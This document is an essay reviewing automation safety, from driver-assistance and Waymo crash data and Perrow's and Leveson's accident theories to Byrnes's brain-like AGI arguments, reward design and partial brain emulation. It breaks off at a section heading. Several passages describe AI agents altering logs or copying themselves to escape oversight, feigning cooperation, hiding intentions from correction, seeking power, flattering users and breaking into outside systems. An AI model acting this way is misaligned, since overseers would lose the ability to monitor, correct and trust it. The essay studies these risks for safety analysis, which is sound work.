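Many new cars offer partial automation, which steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches. IIHS (2024), a safety organisation that US insurers fund, found little evidence that these systems prevent crashes. Among Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce claims further.

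*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crashes among cars of the same models with different features. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while those with only warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer. ProPILOT Assist may not explain the extra benefit, which was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. Cars with ProPILOT Assist were also more likely to have better headlights, and the differences between the groups were greatest in the dark.

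These results show no clear benefit from partial automation, but they do not show that it makes cars more dangerous than ordinary ones. The vehicles were five to eleven years old, and newer systems may perform better.

Fuller automation has a much stronger record, at least for Waymo, whose taxis drive without anyone at the wheel in parts of several US cities. The latest peer-reviewed crash rates come from Waymo's own researchers, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). Insurance-Canada.ca (2025) carries the company's summary of the results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) makes an independent comparison for the IIHS, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports one based on insurance claims. Waymo also publishes a running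 tally.

| Source | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Human crash rates from police and state mileage records | 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same urban areas and years, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police |
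| Insurance claims, in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars, with modern driver assistance | 86% fewer property-damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo | About 271 million, to June 2026 | Average human driver over the same distance in the same cities | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

The insurance comparison accounts for Waymo's cars being newer than most. The reductions were only slightly larger, at 88% and 92%, when Waymo was compared with all drivers, regardless of what they drove. Other differences remain. The human averages include drunk and exhausted drivers, Waymo's cars kept to mapped city streets, and the IIHS researchers could not match the two groups by time of day.

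The results also vary by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two reportable crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so the Austin figure is very weak evidence.

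Injury figures for driverless taxis need particular care because an empty taxi puts fewer people at risk, however well it drives. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of the driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. Among crashes above a threshold of severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap.

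These studies don't directly compare partial and full automation. Private owners use partial systems mostly on highways, and researchers compared their cars with similar cars without the feature. Waymo runs a professionally maintained fleet, mostly on city streets, and the studies compared it with drivers from the general public. The evidence suggests that supervised automation adds little safety and a well-developed driverless service adds a lot, but it is still uncertain whether there is a dangerous stage in between.

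Waymo found one way around that stage. In 2017 its chief executive, John Krafcik, said that the company had given up an earlier driver-assistance project after filming employees who napped or used their phones at the wheel. It concentrated instead on cars that would not need a person to take over. But it still had to test unfinished versions on public roads with trained people supervising them, as Uber did.

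### Single parts that helped

Other additions to cars made them safer without the rest of a driverless system. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, then brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2007 that it prevents 34% of single-vehicle crashes in passenger cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles. It has been compulsory on new US cars since the 2012 model year.

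Automatic emergency braking helped too, as the Rogue figures show. In BMW and Mini vehicles, IIHS associated automatic braking and collision warning with a 13% fall in claims for damage to other people's property. The institute also found more broadly that claims drop further as manufacturers combine several such features. Adding one desirable part therefore brought an improvement here, although under the theory of the second best it may not.

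Stability control and emergency braking leave the driver's job as it was. They do nothing for most of a journey, so drivers have little chance to come to rely on them, and if they fail to act, the driver is in roughly the same position as someone whose car doesn't have them. Lane-keeping systems, by contrast, work continuously and change the job from driving to watching.

But a part that rarely acts can still be dangerous. MCAS also did nothing on a normal flight, but its false activations could repeatedly force an airliner's nose down near the ground, whereas a false activation of stability control can brake a wheel briefly. To judge whether a new part is safe on its own, engineers need to know what happens when it acts wrongly, as well as when it fails to act.

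### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, even with careful operators and good components. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads rapidly to the next, with little slack and no easy way to stop the process or isolate the fault.

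Perrow regards both complexity and tight coupling as necessary for such accidents. A university is complex, but there is usually time to fix what goes wrong. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A nuclear plant has both properties.

By this reasoning, adding a safeguard can create a new danger because it adds interactions. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where the builders had installed zirconium plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow's argument therefore gives little reason to think that finishing a system makes it safe, since a finished system has more parts that can interact. Slowing the system down or separating its parts may do more good than adding another safeguard.

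The theory is hard to test, though, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and both are easy to find after an accident. The cases above also involved a lot of ordinary negligence. AECL dismissed reports from hospitals, and Uber could not document how often it checked its videos of operators.

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who investigated the Therac-25, gives a more practical account in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), where she treats accidents as failures of control. Anything that keeps a process safe, whether a thermostat, a pilot, a company or a regulator, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback on what is happening, and a picture of the process accurate enough to choose the right action. If one of these is inadequate, an accident can occur even when every component works as designed.

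Under this account, control can go wrong in four ways:

- Nobody takes a necessary action. Uber's car did not apply full braking because its design ruled that out when a crash was unavoidable.
- Someone or something takes an unsafe action, as when MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a bad reading.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

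Leveson and Turner say that in most computer-related accidents, the flaws were in the software's requirements, which left something out or mishandled certain conditions. They call the Therac-25 fairly unusual because coding errors contributed to its accidents. Ariane 5 fits the more common pattern, since its conversion routine did what it was written to do for Ariane 4.

In Leveson's account, the component missing from a partial system may also be a channel of information between people. In January 1986 AECL knew about overdose reports from other hospitals, but in February it told the Yakima clinic that there had been no other incidents, a failure that better software would not have corrected.

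### How far the comparison with AI holds

Accident reports are a biased sample, because commissions investigate bridges that fall and most bridges are built without killing anyone. The cases therefore show that half-built machines can be dangerous in certain ways, but not how often they are or how much AI development resembles them.

A deeper problem with these comparisons is that engineers usually know what a bridge or a radiotherapy machine is supposed to do. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) draws on about five and a half years among engineers who built systems such as submarine missile guidance and a sensor for a probe to the Sun's outer atmosphere. They started from a specification of what the device had to do and the conditions it had to survive. They built models that predicted its performance from the properties of its components,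 then took many measurements in tests so that any mismatch with the models would reveal something they had overlooked.

Byrnes is answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who has criticised people worried about AI catastrophe for rejecting the safety practices of other professions. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages describing how AI systems should behave in different applications and what error rates are acceptable. Byrnes imagines an AGI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. Much of the value of such an AGI would come from doing things its makers could not have described in advance.

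Byrnes rejects the objection that developers only have to specify what the system must *not* do, because a capable system would find loopholes in any list of literal prohibitions. If the system reliably followed the spirit of the rules, one rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Engineers don't yet know how to guarantee that a system will obey either the letter or the spirit of its rules.

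A commenter on the essay proposes Leveson's methods as a middle course. Designers would specify the outcomes to prevent and the conditions that make them possible, without describing every correct action. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, the designers make sure it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. This seems workable for an agent with a limited job, since developers can list the accounts it must not touch and the actions that need approval. It is less convincing for Byrnes's company-running AGI, whose inventions might create dangers that nobody had listed.

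Another commenter recommends starting with high reliability on narrow tasks, even if that leaves the larger problems unsolved. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car to work on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Even a 99.99% success rate on the track would be weak evidence of how the car would handle the rain, and engineers could predict that only if they understood the car deeply.

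The Tempe crash supports Byrnes on this point, even though driving is far easier to specify than running a company. Uber's fleet had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they often met people crossing outside crosswalks, yet the design did not account for them. The aftermath also shows that a known gap in a specification can be repaired. When Uber's engineers ran later software on a simulation of the crash, it identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

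Byrnes still considers engineering practices relevant to AGI. An AGI able to spread and entrench its power would have to behave well the first time it had the chance, much as the solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it reached the Sun's atmosphere. Byrnes considers deep understanding and quantitative testing the bare minimum for that. He expects any useful specification to concern the system's motivation more than its individual actions, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

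AI has some advantages over the older machines. Developers can run many copies in simulation before release, and one commenter suggests that a data centre full of AI systems would provide redundancy, as long as most of them were trustworthy. But redundancy protects against faults that occur independently, and copies of one AI model share the same training, so they may share the same faults. Ariane 5's backup unit failed for the same reason as the main one because the two were identical.

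AI components may also be harder to withdraw than these machines were. Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash, regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and AECL recalled the Therac-25. A company can likewise switch off an AI service it runs itself, but nobody can recall a learning method once it has been published.

The older machines also could not interfere with the people overseeing them. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which discusses Leveson's book of the same name, identifies this as the main difference from AI. The essay's author has modelled loss-of-control risks for the UK government. For instance, a company monitors its AI agents through logs, and an agent might alter the logs or copy itself to a place where the company keeps none. AI could also weaken the layers of oversight above the company by influencing courts, regulators or public debate. According to the essay, loss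 of control would probably develop through a series of such breaches, each making the next easier. The essay adds that people could use AI to strengthen the same layers, for example by tracing which system took an action or by helping regulators keep up with the technology.

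## What if the machinery of learning is understood before that of motivation?

Steven Byrnes theorizes that the brain has a learning subsystem, which acquires knowledge and skill from experience, and a steering subsystem, which supplies innate drives such as hunger and sympathy. He doubts that anyone can yet specify an AGI's motives, and he fears that scientists will understand how the brain learns well enough to copy it in software before they can explain why people care about one another. Developers could then build very capable systems without knowing how to make them kind.

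### Two parts of the brain

Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain. It includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum. He holds that these regions learn from scratch, so everything a person knows about debt or soy sauce comes from experience. Genes determine how the regions learn, but early in life the regions' output is useless, like that of an untrained artificial neural network.

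The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, deep in the brain. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that handles special cases, a long list of separate rules. One rule raises goosebumps in the cold. Another makes a mouse run when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, since the shape is often a diving bird. The brainstem has its own visual system for this because the visual cortex has to learn its patterns, and genes cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will store this one.

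The steering subsystem also sends signals that train the learning subsystem. A squirrel's cortex and a person's learn in roughly similar ways, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's rewards things like high social status.

Reinforcement learning in AI works on the same principle. A program acts, receives a number called a reward from a short piece of code called the reward function, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. It gets better at winning if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the same program gets better at losing if someone swaps the signs.

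Byrnes's central example is MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns a model of how each game works. If its reward were always zero, he argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), it would make random moves forever, because no outcome would count as better than any other. It would not come to care about justice either. Byrnes thinks that kindness in people comes from social drives in the steering subsystem.

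The example shows only that such a program needs some reward before it will pursue anything, not that kindness needs a reward of its own. A program with a different reward might learn to cooperate because cooperating helps it get that reward. Byrnes accepts this but does not count it as an ethical motive. A program that helps people only to win allies has no reason to help them once it no longer needs allies. He points to high-functioning sociopaths to show that intelligence does not require the usual social drives. They can carry out elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly, but ethics does not motivate them.

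Some experiments place social drives in the hypothalamus. In Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after it ends.

It is harder to explain how fixed rules can respond to learned ideas. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels shame, though no innate circuit can contain the idea of a scientist. Byrnes's answer, as Marblestone describes it, is that the brain has hundreds or thousands of predictors, each learning to anticipate one signal from the steering subsystem. Babies laugh when tickled because an innate circuit detects slight danger in a safe setting. As a child's understanding grows, the predictor for that signal starts responding to jokes too.

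This part of the theory is speculative. It also blurs the division between learning and motivation, because Byrnes places the predictors in the learning subsystem, so explaining sympathy would require understanding some of the learning machinery too.

### Why the dangerous order may come first

Byrnes sorts the drives that developers might give an AGI into three groups.

| Drives | Examples | Would developers include them? |
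|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to people and language | Yes, because the system would not work otherwise |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, loyalty, disgust | Only if someone works out how they function and persuades developers to use them |
| Invented for the purpose | Increasing a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | Yes, because they serve the developer's aims |

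Developers can leave out sympathy and still have a system that works. A system with an invented drive may even perform well for years. If its reward depends on the balance of a bank account, the system will earn money in ordinary ways, and its developers will see only good results, until it becomes capable enough to hack the bank's website.

The focus of current research makes matters worse. According to Byrnes, nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how a reward signal changes the learner but seldom how the brain calculates the reward. He says AI research has the same imbalance, and that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. These are his impressions as an insider, and he gives no count of researchers or papers. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous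 driving* provides firmer evidence from one field. It reports that eight simple checks found flaws in nearly all the reward functions from leading published research on self-driving cars.

The cortex is probably also the easier part to understand. It handles vision, speech and mathematics with much the same arrangement of cells, so a scientist who knew how one patch learns would know a great deal about the rest. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of circuits that each do something different, so understanding one would not help as much with the others. Researchers have studied only a few of these circuits closely, usually because they are linked to disease. For example, they know a lot about the hunger circuits because they study obesity.

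In the example of the village, the learning algorithm is the boiler and an understanding of social drives is the valve. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a scenario in which the learning algorithm comes first. One group has a working brain-like AGI that is indifferent to human welfare. The developers know this and ask for help, but other groups are only a year or two behind, possibly a few months.

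### What the cell counts show

Biologists have found signs of such a division in mouse brain cells. Several teams had already sorted mouse neurons into thousands of types by which genes were active in each cell. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compared the number of types in each brain region with the number of neurons there.

The greatest variety of cell types is in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus consist largely of the same types repeated many times. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one estimated that it might contain 1,000 types.

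Chen and Macosko describe the relationship as a power law, which one can write as

T = c·Nᵇ

Here T is the number of cell types, N is the number of neurons, and b and c are constants. They report that b is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. If b were 0.2 in one region and 1.2 in another, for example, a tenfold increase in neurons would multiply the number of types by about 1.6 in the first and about 16 in the second.

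Their explanation is that a general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of the same unit, while each innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Even swallowing requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing, so that food stays out of the airway.

The pattern fits Byrnes's theory but is not an independent test of it, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, thank him for help with the writing, and group the regions by those subsystems. The thalamus fits poorly because Byrnes has counted it with the learning machinery, while Chen and Macosko list it among the most varied regions. They assign it to neither subsystem.

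Cell types are also not enough to determine whether the cortex learns from scratch. Similar cells could still have different innate wiring, and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker believe that the cortex has specialised abilities from the start. Nor is the variety of cell types in the brainstem enough to determine what all those cells do. The brainstem would need many types to control breathing and swallowing even if sympathy came from somewhere else.

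The counts better support Byrnes's claim about which part will take longer to understand. The steering regions have far more distinct parts, most of them rare, and Chen and Macosko conclude that scientists will have to describe them exhaustively instead of relying on shared principles.

### Mapping the drives first

One remedy, a form of differential development, is to speed up research on the steering subsystem. Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, looks suitable because it should reveal more about drives than about learning. Byrnes reasons that the connections in an adult cortex mostly record what the animal has learned and only indirectly reveal how it learned. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, much of the wiring is innate, so a map would show the circuits researchers want to understand.

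Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, ask the US Congress for $150 million to map five small-mammal brains in five years. They chose animals with contrasting social lives:

- a male and a female mouse
- the prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs
- the tree shrew, which is highly territorial
- the naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies

Researchers could compare the maps to look for circuits that all the species share and circuits associated with a particular way of living. Marblestone and Payne expect new microscopes and software to cut the cost of a mouse map from a billion dollars or more to about $30 million. Under the plan, the first complete map is due by the end of the second year. Marblestone and Payne both have a stake in this approach, since Marblestone co-founded the organisation that pioneered this type of research project and Payne runs one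 of its projects, which develops the mapping technology.

The brain maps may come too late to help. An engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of a fruit fly's brain has said that expecting a complete mouse map within about a decade is somewhat optimistic. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he would not be surprised if it came earlier or later than that. Researchers would also have to interpret the maps, and a map of the wiring alone leaves out much of the brain's chemical signalling. Byrnes also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so voles and mice may be poor guides to them.

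The maps could also help researchers understand the machinery of learning before that of motivation, because a whole-brain map includes the cortex. Marblestone and Payne list training in brain-inspired AI engineering and designs for more efficient chips among the project's benefits. Byrnes expects little harm from this, because scientists already have a lot of data on the structure of the cortex. He also sees a possible benefit in bringing human whole-brain emulation closer.

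### Designing a reward

Researchers can also work on reward functions directly, without waiting for brain maps, though this is difficult. A developer may intend, for example, to penalise lies, but the program is penalised only when something detects the lie, so in practice the penalty is for getting caught. Nearly all existing reward functions likewise depend only on outward behaviour. In *Reward function design: a starter pack*, Byrnes argues that such reward functions will eventually teach a capable system to appear cooperative while it looks for chances to misbehave.

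He thinks human social drives avoid this because they respond to thoughts. People can feel good just because they believe a distant friend is happy, or feel proud of something nobody else saw. An AI equivalent would calculate part of the reward from the system's internal states, which requires at least a crude way to read them.

Even a good reward function may not produce the intended goals. Many people avoid an addictive drug they would find intensely rewarding because they have learned to value other things more. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own rewards. This is sensible in a person, but if an AI system could do the same, its developers would struggle to predict what it would end up pursuing.

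Copying human drives into a machine would be only a start. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* focuses on sympathy, which makes people want their friends to be happy, and on the desire for approval, which he thinks grows into pride, honesty and respect for social norms. A powerful system with sympathy alone might put everyone on a heroin drip to keep them happy. The desire for approval could restrain it, but Byrnes is unsure whether a system would stay honest if it were too powerful to get caught. The system might also care about the wrong things, ignoring people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

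Some researchers doubt that safe motives need to resemble human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. If so, it would matter less if we understood the machinery of learning before we understood human drives.

*The reward problem* calls on researchers to stop writing reward functions by hand and find other ways to produce them. Byrnes argues that choosing rewards automatically doesn't help if every candidate would make the system dangerous, so someone must first find a set that contains good ones. But he agrees that the best strength for each drive may be hard to predict without trial and error.

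### Three reasons for less concern

The entrepreneur and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins divides the brain much as Byrnes does but draws the opposite conclusion. He compares the cortex's model of the world to a map, which can show how to get somewhere but provides no motive for going. In his view, developers who copy only the cortex can leave out greed and the urge to survive.

Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would be harmless but says that nobody intends to stop there. People want AI that can invent things and run companies, which requires it to pursue goals. Even a mild goal such as curiosity could cause trouble, because a curious system might seek power over its circumstances so that nobody could deprive it of new things to explore. Hawkins makes a good case that a learning system without goals would be safe, but his case does not cover what other people might add once the method is public.

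Another hope is that good motives come with intelligence. Byrnes associates Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with the view that motivation is part of intelligence, so nobody will have a powerful AGI until they have also solved the problem of its motives. He agrees about curiosity, but thinks sociopaths show that intelligence doesn't require kindness. Sociopaths are imperfect evidence, since they have some social drives and grew up among other people, but they do show that great ability can exist without an ordinary conscience. They don't show that a machine would lack one by default. Byrnes's case for that rests on incentives, because an indifferent AGI could make its owner a lot of money for as long as cooperation served its goals.

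It may become clear later which drives to give an AI. Dileep George, an AI researcher who studies the cortex, expects people to adapt as problems appear. Byrnes replies that the details of how the cortex learns will not reveal which drives to choose. Today developers run an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. This works well until an agent can foresee the correction and hide its intentions.

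That is a good reason not to leave the whole problem until the end, but some of the work on motives may have to wait for at least a weak version of the learning system. In Byrnes's own theory, part of human motivation is in the learning subsystem, and he expects to need trial and error to set the strength of the drives.

### Language models and human values

The argument so far assumes that AGI will resemble the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety instead think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Marblestone concedes in *Asterisk* that Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety if sufficiently large language models are enough.

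Language models also seem to have acquired some of the missing half already. *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that before about 2022, most people thinking about AI risk assumed that nobody could convey human values, or even the meaning of an instruction, to a computer. Language models can now take in both to some extent, so people can work on alignment, though they have not solved it. On this view, the same training that makes a model capable also gives it a rough understanding of what people care about.

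Understanding values is different from acting on them, as the example of sociopaths suggests. But Byrnes doesn't rely on that distinction in his reply, because he thinks language models do more than understand values. He explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that a model learns to predict what people write and then writes the same sort of thing itself, so it tends to behave roughly as people do without anyone having to design a reward for kindness.

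Byrnes doubts, however, that imitation can lead to superintelligence. He accepts that a language model can go a step beyond its training data, as an expert can, but people went much further over thousands of years, inventing language, science and industry with nobody to copy. He asks what would happen if millions of language models spent the equivalent of thousands of years sealed in a virtual world. If they could not make similar progress, developers would eventually turn to another kind of AI. If developers changed the models so that they could, Byrnes thinks the change would have to involve a powerful drive to achieve goals. In either case, developers could no longer rely on imitation of people to keep the system decent.

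One commenter on the essay objects that if a model begins by imitating people, it might keep human-like goals as it gets better at pursuing them. Byrnes answers that centuries of further learning would dilute the influence of the text it first learned from. Both claims are predictions, since nobody has run a comparable experiment.

In January 2026, Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* described language models as falling comically short of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without help. The evidence on how far they can go has since shifted. Later that year, in Mollick's test, Claude Fable 5.2 chose a small business and prepared its first products from a single instruction. This is far from the task Byrnes set, but it is a start on that kind of work.

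Companies also no longer train language models by imitation alone. *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (Byrnes, 2026) links each stage of a modern model's training to a typical fault. Byrnes based it on other people's reports because he does not use language models heavily.

| Training | What the model learns to do | Typical fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Write what people would write | Human vices | In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife |
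| Human ratings | Win people's approval | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Automatic checks | Pass the test | Ruthless pursuit of the literal goal | Models from several companies broke into outside computer systems |
| Ratings from another AI model | Convince the judge | Trickery, mainly on hard tasks | Models that oversell poor work |

Imitation passes on bad conduct as well as good. In one experiment that Byrnes cites, a model trained on insecure computer code began to display a wide range of human vices. The training presumably did not erase the model's knowledge of human values, so that knowledge did not guarantee good behaviour.

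The other stages are more relevant to Byrnes's prediction. In the comments on the essay, he says companies relied mostly on imitation until mid-2024, then added more reward-based training to make their models more capable. This brought new faults, as he expected, but the models still behave sensibly in many ways. Byrnes himself expects a model that learns from an AI judge to keep a common-sense reading of its instructions, because the judge can follow roughly what they mean.

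*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) came about because the interviewer was surprised that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become so capable while staying friendly and willing to accept correction. That combination would be hard to explain if reward-based training quickly erased what a model had learned by imitating people.

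## Is partial brain emulation worse than none, and worse than a complete one?

Byrnes fears that scientists will discover how brains learn and use that knowledge to build something new. Whole brain emulation would instead copy one person's brain into software, accurately enough that the program would keep behaving like that person for years.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who writes online as TsviBT, published an essay in the second half of 2026 arguing that research toward brain emulation is harmful by default. He would welcome a finished emulation, but he thinks solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad, and that a project that makes real progress will probably end up in that range. The percentages are rough, since nobody has a scale for measuring how much of the problem has been solved.

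He worries about partial brain emulation, meaning a computer model of some of the brain's working parts, or the knowledge needed to make one. Such a model does not have to think or speak. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count.

### The value of the whole and the cost of the parts

An emulated person would start with human values. They could run faster than a biological brain, edit their own mind to become more intelligent, and perhaps find a way to stop anyone from building an AGI that kills everyone. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is dangerous, because the editing might damage the person's values and power might corrupt them. He would take the risk because he thinks AGI will most likely wipe out humanity otherwise.

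The partial results have no such benefit, in his view, and AI developers could use them to build AGI sooner. They also arrive first, so the world bears their cost even if the project later succeeds. In simplified form, if p is the chance that the project finishes, B is the fall in the risk of catastrophe if it does, and C is the rise in risk from the partial results, then

net reduction in risk = p × B − C

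Suppose a finished emulation would cut the risk by 20 percentage points and the partial results would add 2. The project is then worth starting only if it has more than a 10% chance of finishing. Benson-Tilsen thinks the project is unlikely to finish and its partial results would add a lot of risk, and he gives four main reasons.

### Why research would stop in the middle

Some brain functions are much harder to copy than others. An emulation needs both a scan of a particular brain's wiring and a set of rules for how neurons behave and change. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, Binder (2026) sorts these rules by how quickly they act.

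| What the rules describe | Time over which it happens | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| How a neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds | Equations that scientists have tested for decades |
| Brief changes in the strength of connections | Up to a few seconds | Less complete |
| Lasting changes in their strength | Minutes to hours | Models that match laboratory results but may fail in natural conditions |
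| Growth and loss of connections | Days to weeks | Least complete |

Most brain emulations so far leave out the brain's lasting changes. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't learn or form memories. Benson-Tilsen thinks a copy of a person that works for only a minute would be about as useful as a present-day language model. A useful emulation needs the rules that govern these slower changes, which are also the rules an AI developer would most like to have.

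His next premise is that researchers will copy ability before human character. He supports this with examples he calls fanciful, but Binder, who is sceptical of emulation for other reasons, supplies better evidence. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while much smaller chemical changes, from antidepressants, sedatives or lack of sleep, alter people's emotions and memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would therefore probably remain coherent while its personality drifted from the original's.

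Benson-Tilsen also expects researchers to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. They can't watch individual connections change over days in an intact brain, because the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue, but they can train the missing parts of a model until the whole performs well. It is easier to train for usefulness than for likeness to a person, so this adds ability without much human character. He imagines an emulation that matches a person for 30 seconds and then becomes steadily more alien as the trained substitutes for the brain's learning rules change it.

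A harmless version of this happened in September 2026, after scientists published a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system. Hobbyists connected models based on the map to video games, and one model appeared to play Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that its creator had overtrained it on one song. The model made little use of its visual input and failed on other songs. A viewer could easily have credited the fly's brain for a performance that came largely from the training.

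His last premise is that other people will reuse whatever the project learns. The fly map took Google, the Janelia research campus and the University of Cambridge ten years, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Two days after the map was published, a graduate student named Evan Smith used it to steer a fly in Minecraft, with help from GPT-6 Astra. This shows how quickly outsiders can pick up open data, but not that they can turn brain data into more capable AI, because a simulated fly offers AI companies nothing they need.

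Some companies do want the more valuable parts. Flourish, a startup that studies real neurons to build AI that needs less power, has raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). Benson-Tilsen cites one of its neuroscientists, who hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm. He also points out that if such a company finds the algorithm first, an emulation project would have little left to reveal, and racing to finish a human emulation might make sense.

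Partial results could also do good. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience behind emulation might lead early on to fast connections between brains and computers, which could help with alignment. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says more broadly that neuroscience and brain imaging have many other uses, most of them good. Benson-Tilsen's C is therefore a net figure, and it could be negative for some kinds of research.

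### Secrecy, and copying without understanding

If the danger comes from other people reusing the parts, a project might try to avoid it by keeping everything secret until it had a complete emulation. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is implausible for such long and complex research, and Binder's figures support him. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and, at the peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A secret project would need several times as many people as the whole field has now, and would have to keep them from taking what they knew elsewhere.

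Another idea is to copy the brain without learning how it works. The economist Robin Hanson has compared this to running old software on a new computer through an emulator, which imitates the old machine and can be built without knowing what the software does. *Against Whole Brain Emulation* objects that this is convenient only when the software is much more complex than the emulator. A brain emulator would itself be complex, because it would have to reproduce the behaviour of living cells.

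Benson-Tilsen grants that the plan is logically possible. With a scanner that recorded every atom, a project could simulate the atoms and discard everything if the simulation failed. A real project would need shortcuts, such as small test models and trained components, which are themselves partial emulations. Even a perfect copying method would not avoid the problem, because anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, duplicate it many times and train the result.

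Benson-Tilsen gives the same answer to a commenter who would start by emulating flies and mice and move on to humans only after many checks. The commenter is confident that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence by itself. Benson-Tilsen worries that somebody else would enlarge its cortex. He asks whether, if that failed with a mouse, it would also fail with a monkey or a chimpanzee, which the cautious project would have to emulate next.

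Byrnes agrees that copying the brain without understanding it is impractical. He notes that the fastest modern computer cannot simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 game Pong at the game's normal speed. But he takes this as a reason to worry less about crude emulations and more about people who work out the logic of the cortex.

### Judging each project or distrusting them all

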